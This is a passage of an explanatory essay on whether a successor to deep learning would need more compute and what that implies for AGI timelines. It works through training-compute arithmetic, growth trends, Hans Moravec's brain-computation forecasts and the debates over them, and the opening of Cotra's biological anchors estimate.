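# Whether future AI breakthroughs will need more compute than deep learning, and what that means for AGI timelines

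## What the question is, and why compute matters to it

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work humans can. Definitions vary, so two forecast dates are comparable only if they define AGI similarly. An AGI timeline is a forecast of when AGI will arrive, usually a probability distribution over years.

People with short timelines, who put a good deal of probability on AGI arriving in the next few years, mostly assume that today's methods will suffice if developers keep scaling and improving them. Some researchers instead think that at least one important idea is still missing. If they are right, we don't know when somebody will have that idea or how much compute it will need. Compute is the amount of calculation a computer system performs, or can perform, for a task.

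80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, an overview that the careers charity last revised in October 2026, argues that current methods may be enough to reach AGI. It traces recent progress to larger base models, training that teaches them to reason, more computation per question, and software that turns them into agents that can carry out multi-step tasks. All four seem likely to continue until at least 2028. When one source of progress has begun to run out, researchers have found another, about every one or two years, and deeper advances have come roughly once a decade. On this view, the trend already includes a new idea or two.

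The doubters disagree about how much is missing. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* describes two of their positions. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks the first AGI may still come out of deep learning but not out of large language models (LLMs), the text-predicting systems behind chatbots. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus expects a combination of deep learning with something else. In IBM's *Beyond big models*, Francesca Rossi similarly argues for joining neural networks to structured reasoning. Her article's example of a limit, failure at schoolroom arithmetic, is now out of date, but the argument doesn't depend on it. 80,000 Hours reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks AI will not master most jobs until it can keep learning on the job and learn from far fewer examples.

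Someone can agree with the doubters and still hold a short timeline. One speaker in the online dialogue *Do confident short timelines make sense?* repeats an argument from the scenario *AI 2027* that language models only need to improve at the skills that speed up AI research. The faster research would then produce the other improvements.

Astral Codex Ten estimates when a missing idea might come using Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that a wait that has lasted *T* years will probably last about *T* more. In its usual form, the chance that the wait ends within the next *t* years is *t* / (*t* + *T*). The transformer, the network design underlying today's LLMs, dates from 2017, nine years ago, so the rule gives a 25% chance of an equally large advance within three years and a 50% chance within nine. For an advance as large as modern deep learning, which the blog dates to 2010, the chance reaches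 25% in a little over five years.

The rule suits someone who knows only how much time has passed, and its answer depends heavily on which breakthroughs count as comparable. The same blog's list of landmarks includes the multi-layer perceptron of 1967. If AGI needs a breakthrough as fundamental as that one, the 25% point moves out to about twenty years. So the argument works against the view that LLMs are the wrong approach, but much less well against the view that neural networks are.

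Astral Codex Ten argues that most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT were spent scaling up, and that because "we've already scaled up", a laboratory with a new method in 2030 could quickly give it enough compute to train a model the size of a human brain. This may well be true, but it assumes that the new method will need no more compute than laboratories have by then. If it needs a thousand times more, the wait would be a little over four years, provided the compute used for the largest training runs keeps growing fivefold a year. If growth drops to 50% a year, which 80,000 Hours thinks possible from 2029 if chip-making equipment runs short, the wait would be about seventeen years. If the method needs far less compute than today's models, there would be no wait, and groups much smaller than the leading laboratories could build it too. People were trying to predict when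 AI would arrive from trends in hardware well before deep learning, most famously the roboticist Hans Moravec.

### Deep learning, training and inference

Deep learning trains artificial neural networks with many layers. Such a network is a long chain of simple arithmetic, and billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, determine its output. Training searches for good values for these parameters. In LLM training, the network predicts the next token (a word or part of one) from a stretch of text. A program compares the prediction with the actual next token and calculates the error, called the loss. It then adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss, and repeats this process over trillions of tokens.

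Developers call this stage pretraining. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the loss at the end of pretraining measures how well the raw model compresses text. Reinforcement learning comes next. The model writes out a chain of reasoning for a problem with a checkable answer, such as a mathematics exercise, and if the answer is right, training adjusts the parameters to make similar reasoning more likely. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), holds in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that such techniques mostly harness intelligence that pretraining has already produced.

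Total compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Each operation is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers with decimal places. FLOP/s, the number of operations per second, is a rate rather than a total. Because the totals are huge, people compare them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

A training run's total is easy to estimate. Passing one token through the network costs about 2 FLOP per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out the corrections costs about 4 more. Hence:

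training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Llama 3.1 405B, an LLM that Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on roughly 15 trillion tokens. That makes 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. (Some newer designs use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token, and then only that fraction counts.)

Inference is the use of a finished model. It doesn't correct the model's parameters, so it takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, or 8 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token for a model of Llama's size. An ordinary answer therefore takes a trivial amount of compute compared with the training run, but long reasoning does not. According to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI said its models produced over 100 billion tokens while solving a Millennium problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. A model of Llama's size would use about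 8 × 10²² FLOP to produce that many tokens, more than a five-hundredth of the compute used to train Llama.

A model's error, or loss, falls in a regular way as compute grows. A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates this error to the model's compute, size or data. Methods improve as well, and researchers usually measure this algorithmic progress as the fall in compute needed for a fixed result. An 80,000 Hours article puts it at about threefold a year. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since some base year. By the same article's figures, training compute grows fourfold a year, so effective compute grows twelvefold. All such projections follow a curve that researchers fitted to one family of methods. A new paradigm here means a method different enough from today's LLMs that their scaling laws do not apply to it. The twelvefold figure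 therefore can't be used to predict where such a method would start or how fast it would improve.

### Three meanings of "needs more compute"

Someone who predicts that the next breakthrough will need more compute may have any of three claims in mind.

One claim is that the finished system will take more FLOP than today's models, either to train or for each use. Someone who thinks AGI must match all the computation in a human childhood is making this kind of claim, about *system compute*.

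Another possibility is that *finding* the method will take more compute. The compute needed to find a method is its *search cost*. Researchers try many ideas that fail, and most trials involve a training run of some size. The compute they use for these trials is called experiment compute. A method could take an enormous amount of compute to find, yet need very little in its final form.

The remaining claim is that some methods may beat older ones only above a certain amount of compute, a *scale threshold*. Below it they look no better, or worse, so a researcher with a small computer would try the idea, see no improvement and drop it.

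A breakthrough can need little compute in one of these senses and a lot in another. The big advance of 2024, the reinforcement learning that taught LLMs to reason, needed little extra training. 80,000 Hours estimates that the Chinese company DeepSeek spent only $1 million on computing power for this stage of its R1 model. But the method needed a strong pretrained model to start from. It did not seem to work before 2023, because single steps of reasoning were so unreliable that the chains went wrong, which left no right answers to reinforce. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, Pachocki names GPT-4 as the model that could use written-out reasoning productively. This puts the scale threshold somewhere near the largest models of 2023. The finished systems also take more compute to run, since they can usefully write about a hundred times as much text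 before answering. Outsiders know least about how much compute went into finding the method.

The three also delay AGI in different ways. A high search cost delays the discovery, while a high system cost delays what comes after it, until hardware improves enough. A scale threshold sets a date before which hardly anyone could have noticed that the method works, but it causes no further delay once ordinary research budgets have passed it. Evidence for one claim is often mistaken for evidence for another, so the evidence below is sorted by these three names.

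### Where compute stands

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. The largest known training run is that of xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, which the research institute Epoch AI estimates took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is 25 times as much as GPT-4 in 28 months, or roughly fourfold growth a year. The longer trend is slightly steeper. The November 2026 edition of Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. That amounts to about 10,000-fold growth in total. The cost of training is rising 3.5-fold a year.

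These numbers are less certain than they look. For some models, Epoch AI estimates compute from parameter count and dataset size, using the formula above. For others, it has to infer compute from benchmark scores, as with its low-precision figure of 1.6 × 10²⁵ for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. There is no public estimate to rely on for the closed frontier models of 2026, so the size of today's frontier runs, the largest training runs of their time, can only be extrapolated.

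Existing hardware gives a rough idea of how large a training run could be. The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has computing capacity equivalent to 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, each of which peaks at about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in the number format common in training. At 40% of that peak, it could repeat GPT-4's training in about nine hours. In a hundred days it could perform 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, ten times the compute used to train Grok 4. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, and the top developers together probably used less than half.

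CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that one of the largest AI models of 2020 had used 600,000 times the compute of the 2012 model that made deep learning popular, which works out at a bit over fivefold growth a year. It judged that this growth could not last and thought a slowdown might already have begun. Training compute has kept growing about fivefold a year since then, but there are now better reasons to expect a slowdown. Total AI computing power sold per quarter is growing only 2.5-fold a year, and training runs cannot outgrow the supply of chips forever. About a third of the past growth came from training for longer, and Epoch AI calculates that runs beyond nine months stop making economic sense, a limit that developers should reach around 2027.

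### What AI can do in late 2026

Pretraining is still improving models, although it was reasonable to doubt this in 2025. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes the disappointment over GPT-4.5, a very large model that was worse at coding than a smaller rival. OpenAI has since published loss figures for 13 of its models, and *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that loss on a fixed set of code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. A forum commenter, gw (2026), suggests in *gw's Shortform* that this was catch-up rather than a new era, because OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem. OpenAI mainly credits long-term research and investment in compute. Either explanation is enough to reject the claim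 that pretraining had reached its limit, but neither separates the effect of larger runs from that of better methods.

The finished models' abilities are very uneven. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra saturated FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems that mathematicians had designed to be beyond AI's reach. 80,000 Hours reports that on software and AI-research tasks from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, the best models succeed half the time at work that takes a skilled person more than 16 hours, up from a few minutes for GPT-4. At 80% reliability the figure drops to about three hours. Anthropic says that its Claude Fable 5.2 directed over 1,000 subagents for eight days and produced a working prototype of an operating system, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. Yet when Hong (2026), in *How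 good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's office, none met the standard for an employee. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* defines AGI as a match for most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, and calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI.

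Most of the failures are in work that no program can check, such as choosing a research direction, judging an argument, or running a long project with unclear aims. Reinforcement learning is hardest to apply to such work. Many people who think AI is missing an idea expect it to concern either this kind of work or learning continually from few examples. 80,000 Hours replies that models are improving at messy tasks about as fast as at tidy ones, though from a lower starting point. Naam disagrees in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that data on real work inside OpenAI and Google show models handling far shorter tasks than the benchmarks imply, and that the gap is widening.

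## Moravec's forecasts and how they turned out

Hans Moravec built robots that could see, first at Stanford in the 1970s and later at Carnegie Mellon University. His programs ran so slowly that he came to think weak computers were the main obstacle to AI. Over the next thirty years he published several estimates of how much computing a human mind takes and when people would be able to afford it. He measured computer speed in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second, where an instruction is one basic step of a program, such as adding two numbers.

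### From the retina to the whole brain

His best-known estimate is in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998). It begins with the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Neuroscientists understand what the retina computes, and robot builders had written programs that compute much the same thing. Besides sensing light, the retina detects edges and movement. About a million nerve fibres carry the results to the brain, each reporting on its own patch of the image, and the retina gets through about ten images a second. A robot vision program needed about 100 instructions to make one such detection. So:

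10⁶ detections × 10 per second × 100 instructions = 10⁹ instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS

Moravec then assumed that the rest of the brain does as much computing per cubic centimetre as the retina does. At 1,500 cubic centimetres, the brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume:

10⁵ × 1,000 MIPS = 10⁸ MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second

Moravec's estimate works out to only 1,000 instructions per second for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons. He admitted this is probably too little to simulate a real neuron. He had in mind efficient programs that do the same job as a group of a thousand neurons without simulating each one.

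One real advantage of this approach is that it starts from what a whole piece of nerve tissue achieves, so the figure already includes whatever mechanisms the retina uses. Moravec made this point in the commentary published with the paper, in reply to Paul Hughes. Hughes had objected that microtubules, tiny structures inside neurons, might also compute, which would raise the requirement at least a hundredfold.

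The weak step is scaling up from the retina to the brain, which Moravec (2000) himself called a "risky extrapolation" in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*. Anders Sandberg pointed out that the retina is flat and unusually regular, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network, and that the brain is only 1,000 to 10,000 times larger than the retina if you compare numbers of neurons instead of volumes. That ratio would lower the estimate to between 10¹² and 10¹³. Sandberg wrote that it made Moravec's figure too small, but his ratio implies that the figure was too large. Sandberg instead counted the signals that pass between columns of cells in the cortex and got 10¹⁶ a second, a hundred times Moravec's figure.

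Moravec preferred volume because evolution could as easily have built two small neurons as one large one, so he expected evolution to get the most computing out of each unit of volume. He conceded that the retina might still not be representative of the rest of the brain. Evolution may have packed more computing into the retina than into other tissue, because vision is so important and the retina has to be so thin. But the retina also has to be transparent, which may have ruled out better designs that the rest of the brain could use.

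Moravec thought chess supported his estimate of the brain's computing power. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary chess program needed about 16,000 instructions per position, so Deep Blue was equivalent to a 3-million-MIPS computer, a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain. The result suggested that Deep Blue and Kasparov were evenly matched, which fits that figure if Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But Moravec had no independent estimate of that fraction. If his figure for the brain had been a hundred times higher, he could have said that Kasparov applied a three-thousandth of it, and nobody could have shown he was wrong.

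### Three estimates and their dates

The figure of 10¹⁴ was Moravec's third estimate. He first wrote one up in 1974, when AI laboratories relied on the PDP-10, a computer that ran at a little under 1 MIPS. In the published version, *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (Moravec, 1978), he compared the PDP-10 with the brain in two ways. He first calculated that human vision performs 10,000 simple operations on million-point images every second, while a PDP-10 took 160 seconds to perform one. That made the PDP-10 1.6 million times slower, but he cut the factor to about 100,000 because a program need not apply every operation to every part of the image. His second comparison used a figure of 40 billion neurons, each able to change state a thousand times a second, and gave a factor of about a million. A million PDP-10s would perform about 10¹² operations a second.

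In *Mind Children* (Moravec, 1988), he again started from the retina and scaled up by the number of neurons, which gave 10¹³. Ten years later he scaled by volume instead, because most neurons in the brain are much larger than those in the retina, and got 10¹⁴.

Each estimate came with a forecast of when the hardware would be affordable, but Moravec's accounts of these forecasts don't quite agree. He looked back on them in the preface to his next book, posted online as *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface* (Moravec, 1998), and again in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004). The AI researcher Paul Christiano also quotes a sentence from the 1988 book itself in a comment under *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021).

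| Operations per second | What he wrote at the time | His 1998 preface | His 2004 account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹² (1974) | $1 million worth of machines by about 1988 | A crash programme of as little as ten years | A few billion dollars and about ten years |
| 10¹³ (1988) | A $10 million supercomputer before 2010, a $1,000 personal computer by 2030 | $10,000 personal computers in forty years, so about 2028 | A $10,000 computer by about 2020 or 2030 |
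| 10¹⁴ (1998) | Home computers before 2030 | $1,000 computers in forty years, so about 2038 | A $1,000 personal computer by about 2030 |

Computing prices fell tenfold about every five years in the 1980s, so the disagreement over whether the 1988 machine would cost $1,000 or $10,000 is minor. The eight-year gap in the last row probably arises because the paper gives a date for the hardware, while the preface gives one for "humanlike competence". In the published book, *Robot* (Moravec, 1999), Moravec expects machines to reach human intelligence by 2040. He seems to have allowed about a decade to get from cheap hardware to human-level intelligence.

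Between 1978 and 1998, Moravec's forecast date slipped by about fifty years, only partly because his estimate of the compute required rose a hundredfold. He had first assumed a national effort like the Apollo programme. When it became clear that nobody would fund one, he based his forecast on a supercomputer instead, and later on a machine that an ordinary researcher could buy.

In the 1970s, Moravec was also far too optimistic about prices. He expected the cost of computing to fall a thousandfold in ten years, so that by about 1988 a million dollars would buy the power of a million PDP-10s. By his own later figures, a million dollars in 1990 bought about 1,000 MIPS, roughly a thousandth of what he had predicted.

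### McCarthy's objection

John McCarthy, who founded the Stanford laboratory where Moravec wrote his thesis, thought that existing computers were already fast enough for human-level AI and that the field lacked theory. Moravec recalls McCarthy joking that the necessary breakthroughs would take "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins".

Both men had supporting evidence. Reasoning programs on 1-MIPS machines proved theorems and played games at a modest human level. On the same machines, Moravec's robot took hours to match the views from its two camera positions, while human vision does far more every tenth of a second.

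Moravec explained the conflict by arguing that people are badly suited to calculation. They use tens of billions of neurons to process about one digit a second. A weak computer can therefore beat a person at arithmetic or match one at formal logic, which led the pioneers of AI to wrongly infer that it had something like the power of a brain. In his essay *Ripples and Puddles*, Moravec conceded that the hardware of the time might seem sufficient for reasoning, but called the idea "preposterous for sensing".

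Moravec also thought the history of the field supported him. From 1960 to 1990, computers in general became about 100,000 times more powerful, but the machines AI researchers used stayed at about 1 MIPS. *Power and Presence* (Moravec, 1998) explains that researchers went from $10 million supercomputers in the mid-1960s to $10,000 workstations in the late 1980s, so their budget per machine fell as fast as the price of computing power. When the power available to a single program began to grow, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, programs began to recognise speech and robots drove across the country.

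The timing alone can't show that more compute caused the progress, because by the 1990s researchers also had thirty more years of ideas to draw on. Chess is better evidence, because computer companies lent chess programmers their fastest machines throughout those decades, and chess programs improved steadily while most of AI stagnated. But even in chess, Moravec credits "a handful of good ideas" as well as a ten-million-fold increase in the number of positions the machines could examine.

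Moravec's case mixes claims about system compute, search compute and scale thresholds. His 10¹⁴ figure is for system compute, meaning the compute needed to run a mind. He was short of search compute in 1978, when he complained that it took hours to test a change to his program and that he couldn't try many promising ideas because they would have made it ten or a hundred times slower. His 1998 remark that old ideas long thought barren were suddenly working describes a scale threshold.

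McCarthy held an early version of the view that AGI depends on a breakthrough that will need little compute. Nobody can rule out a clever program for a 1-MIPS computer, but half a century of work has not produced one, and a single modern AI chip performs about a billion times as many operations a second as the machines that McCarthy thought sufficient. Still, he was right that the field also needed new ideas, a need that Moravec tended to play down. *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* claims that Moravec's path to AI "demands no great theories or insights", because evolution had followed it in small steps without any.

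In the 1978 essay, Moravec compared AI to flight. With a powerful enough engine, almost anything will fly, and engineers learn to build efficient wings only after they have some clumsy aircraft to experiment with. If AI works the same way, the first system to reach human level could use far more compute than necessary, and systems that need much less could follow soon after.

### The exchange with Robin Hanson

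The economist Robin Hanson found the 1998 paper interesting enough to consider shorter timelines, but he thought it ignored some obvious objections. Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, first asked whose computer mattered. If progress depends on the typical researcher's machine, a government could speed up AI by firing most researchers and giving the rest supercomputers. If it depends on the best machine any researcher has, Moravec needed to show that nobody in AI had a fast one between 1960 and 1990, and Hanson thought some had used the Connection Machine, a computer with thousands of small processors.

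Moravec had used one himself. During a sabbatical in 1992, he tried half a dozen ways of running his robot's mapping program on a version with 4,096 processors. The processors took so long to exchange data that he never got more than about 40 MIPS out of it, about twice the speed of his 20 MIPS desktop workstation.

Hanson's other, more fundamental objection concerned Moravec's examples of progress that followed hardware, which were chess, image analysis, speech and handwriting. Many AI researchers had avoided those fields because they thought slow processors limited progress there. They chose fields limited by how much a program knew, and blamed slow progress in those fields on the vast amount of knowledge that somebody would have to encode, which a faster computer wouldn't supply.

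Moravec replied that these researchers had made a giant mistake in trying to skim off the conscious surface of thought. He argued that most human intelligence is unconscious and needs trillions of operations a second and trillions of bytes of accumulated knowledge. Hanson asked whether he accepted that faster hardware might not help anyone acquire that knowledge. Moravec conceded that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers got enormous computers overnight, but he still thought that computer power was "the pacing factor" under the conditions of 1998.

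In hindsight, each was partly right. Today's language models do need an enormous amount of knowledge, which they get from training on text rather than from logical statements typed in by hand. This training takes a great deal of compute, so faster hardware did help with the knowledge problem, but researchers first had to find a method that could learn from text.

A few days later Moravec turned his intuition into a small model. He assumed that a researcher costs $100,000 a year, as does a workstation with full support. He also assumed that the workstation runs at 100 MIPS in year 1, that human-level AI needs 10⁸ MIPS, and that the cost of computing halves every year. The workstation must therefore become a million times faster, which takes 20 doublings. If firing some researchers gives each remaining one *k* times as much computing, the hardware is ready in about year 20 − log₂ *k*.

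| Researchers | Computing for each | Hardware ready |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1× | Year 20 |
| 500 | 2× | Year 19 |
| 125 | 8× | Year 17 |
| 10 | 100× | Year 14 |

So firing 99% of the field would save only six years, and only if the ten people left could make every necessary discovery in the time available. Moravec doubted they could, because he thought that discovery takes a lot of trial and error and that "luck depends on having enough lottery tickets".

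Hanson pointed out that the model was incomplete without the number of trials needed, the resources each would take, and how the rate of successful trials depends on both people and machines. He added that if extra researchers never got in one another's way, the best plan would be to stop all research immediately and hire millions of people on the day hardware became cheap enough. He was in effect asking for an estimate of the total resources the search would take, which Moravec didn't have. Moravec could offer only an upper limit from biology, that evolution had produced intelligence in no more than about 10¹⁸ "survival experiments", counting all the failures.

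Another commentator, Włodzisław Duch, who worked on computational intelligence, recalled that Japan's fifth-generation computer project had boasted about how many logical inferences its machines would make per second, but little had come of it. He thought speed was necessary but that the program's structure mattered too. Moravec answered that a human brain is only a thousand times larger than a mouse's, and nobody expects a mouse to reach human intelligence. He said AI researchers had been trying to reach it with machines that were a hundred million times too weak.

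David Villa asked why nobody would immediately spend $20 million or more on a supercomputer for AI, given how close Moravec thought the hardware was. Moravec said it would take hundreds of millions of dollars and too few people thought it would pay off. He was content to wait because computing was getting exponentially cheaper, whereas spending more would increase computing power only in proportion. He hoped that a mass market for useful robots would then bring in investment "dwarfing any government program". Companies did later invest enormous sums, though more in language models than in robots, so compute for AI has grown much faster in recent years than falling prices alone would have allowed.

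### The kind of AI he expected

Moravec forecast how much compute human-level AI would need, whatever method it used. He did not predict deep learning, and he had a low opinion of neural networks. *The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991) lists them among the fads of the 1980s, together with expert systems, fuzzy logic and massive parallelism, each of which had produced some simple demonstrations and then stalled on real problems. In 1998 he told Sandberg that more specialised ways of organising control and learning seemed much better for robots. He argued that a brain has to work with shallow masses of very slow components, whereas a robot has fast processors that can work through long sequences of steps. The chips that train today's models get most of their speed from doing many operations at once, so he was wrong on this point.

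Moravec's forecasts about learning in general were more accurate. In the 1998 paper he observed that the best programs for 1-MIPS machines were hand-crafted, but that at 100 MIPS a program could have so many parameters that a learning procedure set them better than a programmer could. He expected this trend to continue. He also expected manufacturers to train robots once, on central computers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the robots' own, and then copy the results into every machine they sold. LLM developers now work in much the same way.

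Moravec's near-term forecasts for robots fared badly. In the 1998 preface, he admitted that the household robots he had hoped for in *Mind Children* had not appeared. He then predicted small robot vacuum cleaners by 2005 and capable multipurpose robots by 2010. Only the vacuum cleaners arrived on time. He expected the multipurpose robots to have a lizard's sense of space, and later generations, one per decade, to have the abilities of a mouse, a monkey and finally a human.

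But the 1998 paper's picture of AI progress has held up well. Moravec compared human skills to a landscape that computers were slowly flooding, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. AI systems now solve research-level mathematics, while general-purpose household robots remain far behind.

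Moravec was very wrong about the method but still said something useful about the compute, which is encouraging for anyone trying to forecast an unknown successor to deep learning. How useful his forecast was depends on what he predicted, which people still argue about.

### Did he predict AGI by 2010?

Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, treats Moravec's 1988 forecast as a failed prediction of AGI by about 2010 and uses it to argue against timelines based on biology in general. Several commenters on his essay objected.

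Christiano thought that the reading was uncharitable and probably came from Moravec's prediction that "a humanlike computer" would be available as a $10 million supercomputer before 2010 and as a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. Based on the surrounding text, he thought Moravec expected AI to have large effects sometime between 2010 and 2030, with a wide margin of error. The pseudonymous writer gwern argued from the 1998 paper that Moravec forecast only cheap hardware in the 2020s and left open how long it would take to turn that hardware into powerful systems, because serious research could begin only once the hardware existed.

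Yudkowsky replied that the paper came out ten years after the book, so Moravec might have updated a bad argument in the meantime. This is a fair answer to gwern, but it doesn't address what the book itself says. Jacob Cannell, who also thought that Yudkowsky had attacked a straw man, pointed to a claim that page 68 of *Mind Children* predicts "Human equivalence in 40 years", or 2028. Daniel Kokotajlo then skimmed the book and found a forecast that a personal computer would have human-equivalent computing power within 40 years, and apparently another that machines would surpass people in every important way within 50. Kirkus Reviews (1988) quotes the book's opening as saying that robots with human intelligence "will be common within fifty years", or by 2038.

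So Moravec doesn't predict AGI by 2010 in the book. His dates for human-level AI itself mostly fall between 2028 and 2040, although in his reply to Villa he wrote more loosely of working "patiently towards AI around 2020".

A weaker form of Yudkowsky's criticism still has some force. If hardware sets the pace of AI progress, AI should advance in some way when the hardware arrives. Vanessa Kosoy, another commenter, remarked that computers had already passed Moravec's threshold and there was still no human-level AI. By Moravec's account, several supercomputers had passed 10¹³ operations a second by the early 2000s, and in 2004 Virginia Tech built one out of 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million. The first half of Moravec's 1988 hardware forecast thus came true at least five years early, but nothing resembling AGI followed.

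In the 1998 paper, Moravec had already argued that nobody was likely to use such an expensive machine for AI, and that researchers would have to wait for cheaper ones. But this makes his theory harder to test, because a fast computer that fails to produce AI counts against it only if AI researchers can afford the computer and have had enough time to use it.

Carl Shulman, who thinks that compute should be central to AI forecasting, gave the most favourable verdict. He wrote in 2021 that Moravec's methods were "looking pretty good, given the difficulty of the problem". Progress in AI was years behind Moravec's forecasts, and Moravec had not expected improvements in computing per dollar to slow down. (Until the mid-2000s, smaller transistors used proportionally less power, so chipmakers could keep raising speeds without overheating the chip.) But an AI boom that depended heavily on compute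 had started roughly where Moravec said to look.

### His figures against real systems

Moravec forecast in 1998 that home computers would reach 10¹⁴ operations a second before 2030. Whether they have depends on which operations you count. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a gaming graphics card that launched at $1,999 in 2025, peaks at about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. But if you count only the general-purpose instructions Moravec had in mind, a home computer's main processor is still hundreds of times too slow.

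Training compute is a harder test of Moravec's forecasts. Over a 30-year lifetime, or about 10⁹ seconds, a machine running at Moravec's 10¹⁴ operations a second would perform about 10²³ operations. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that made deep learning popular in 2012, took about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to train. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, which comes to about 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

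| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Time on Moravec's machine | Thirty-year lifetimes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (2012) | 5 × 10¹⁷ | About an hour and a half | 1/200,000 |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3 × 10²³ | 100 years | 3 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2 × 10²⁵ | 6,300 years | 200 |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10²⁶ | 160,000 years | 5,000 |

The comparison is rough because an instruction and a FLOP are different units. Many of the instructions in a vision program fetch data or decide what to do next, and do no arithmetic on decimal numbers. A modern AI chip reaches its peak speed only on large, regular blocks of multiplication and addition. Sandberg had already warned that MIPS figures depend heavily on the benchmark and the type of processor. Moravec said his benchmarks usually agreed to within a factor of two, but he was comparing ordinary computers with one another. An error of a factor of ten either way seems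 possible, so GPT-3's three lifetimes might really be one, or thirty. On any plausible conversion, AlexNet was far below a lifetime and GPT-4 was well above it.

These numbers are evidence against a simple rule, which Moravec never proposed, that AI takes off when training reaches a lifetime of brain computation. Deep learning proved useful at a tiny fraction of that amount, and GPT-4 was not AGI even though its training used about 200 times that amount. Moravec's figure was for running a mind, and he expected training to take more. A year on one of his central training computers, with 1,000 times the power of a brain, would come to about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is 30 lifetimes of brain computation and about a sixth of what GPT-4 took.

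The compute needed to run a model is much closer to his estimate. An LLM the size of Llama 3.1 405B needs about 8 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, so a machine that matched his estimate of 10¹⁴ operations a second could produce about 120 tokens a second, far faster than anyone talks. If a system of that size were enough for AGI, Moravec's figure for the brain would be higher than necessary. He badly underestimated how much computing developers would be willing to put into training. At its peak, the Colossus 2 data centre performs about 15 million times as many operations a second as his estimate for one brain.

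Even large errors in such estimates can matter little for timelines while compute is growing quickly. If compute grows fivefold a year, making up a factor of 200 takes a little over three years, compared with nearly eight if it doubles every year, as Moravec expected.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made a similar forecast in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), but counted connections between neurons. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second on each connection, and got 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, 200 times Moravec's figure. Thirty years at that rate comes to about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations, close to the compute used to train GPT-4. At Moravec's rate, the same number of calculations would take a brain about 6,000 years.

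## Estimates from the brain and from evolution

Moravec estimated how much computing it takes to run a mind. He said much less about how much it takes to produce one, which is far more with deep learning. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, addressed this second question in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), usually called Bio Anchors. TAI stands for transformative AI. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, Cotra meant a model whose copies would together change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. This differs slightly from AGI because such a model need not match people at everything.

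Cotra asked how much compute it would take to train a transformative model with 2020 methods, and then when someone could afford that much. Her biological estimates for the first question span 17 orders of magnitude, depending on what counts as training a human brain.

### From a brain to a training run

Cotra began with the brain's speed, which her colleague Joe Carlsmith had estimated in a separate report the same year. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another, and each passes a signal roughly 0.1 to 2 times a second, for a total of 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals a second. Carlsmith allowed 1 to 100 FLOP for each signal, which gave a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He thought 10¹⁵ FLOP/s was more likely than not enough to do what the brain does, given the right software, and put less than a 10% chance on the requirement being above 10²¹. Cotra took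 10¹⁵ as her central figure, which is ten times Moravec's last estimate and a twentieth of Kurzweil's.

She then assumed that engineers' designs would be somewhat worse than nature's, and raised the figure to 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second. A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second, which for text is three or four words.

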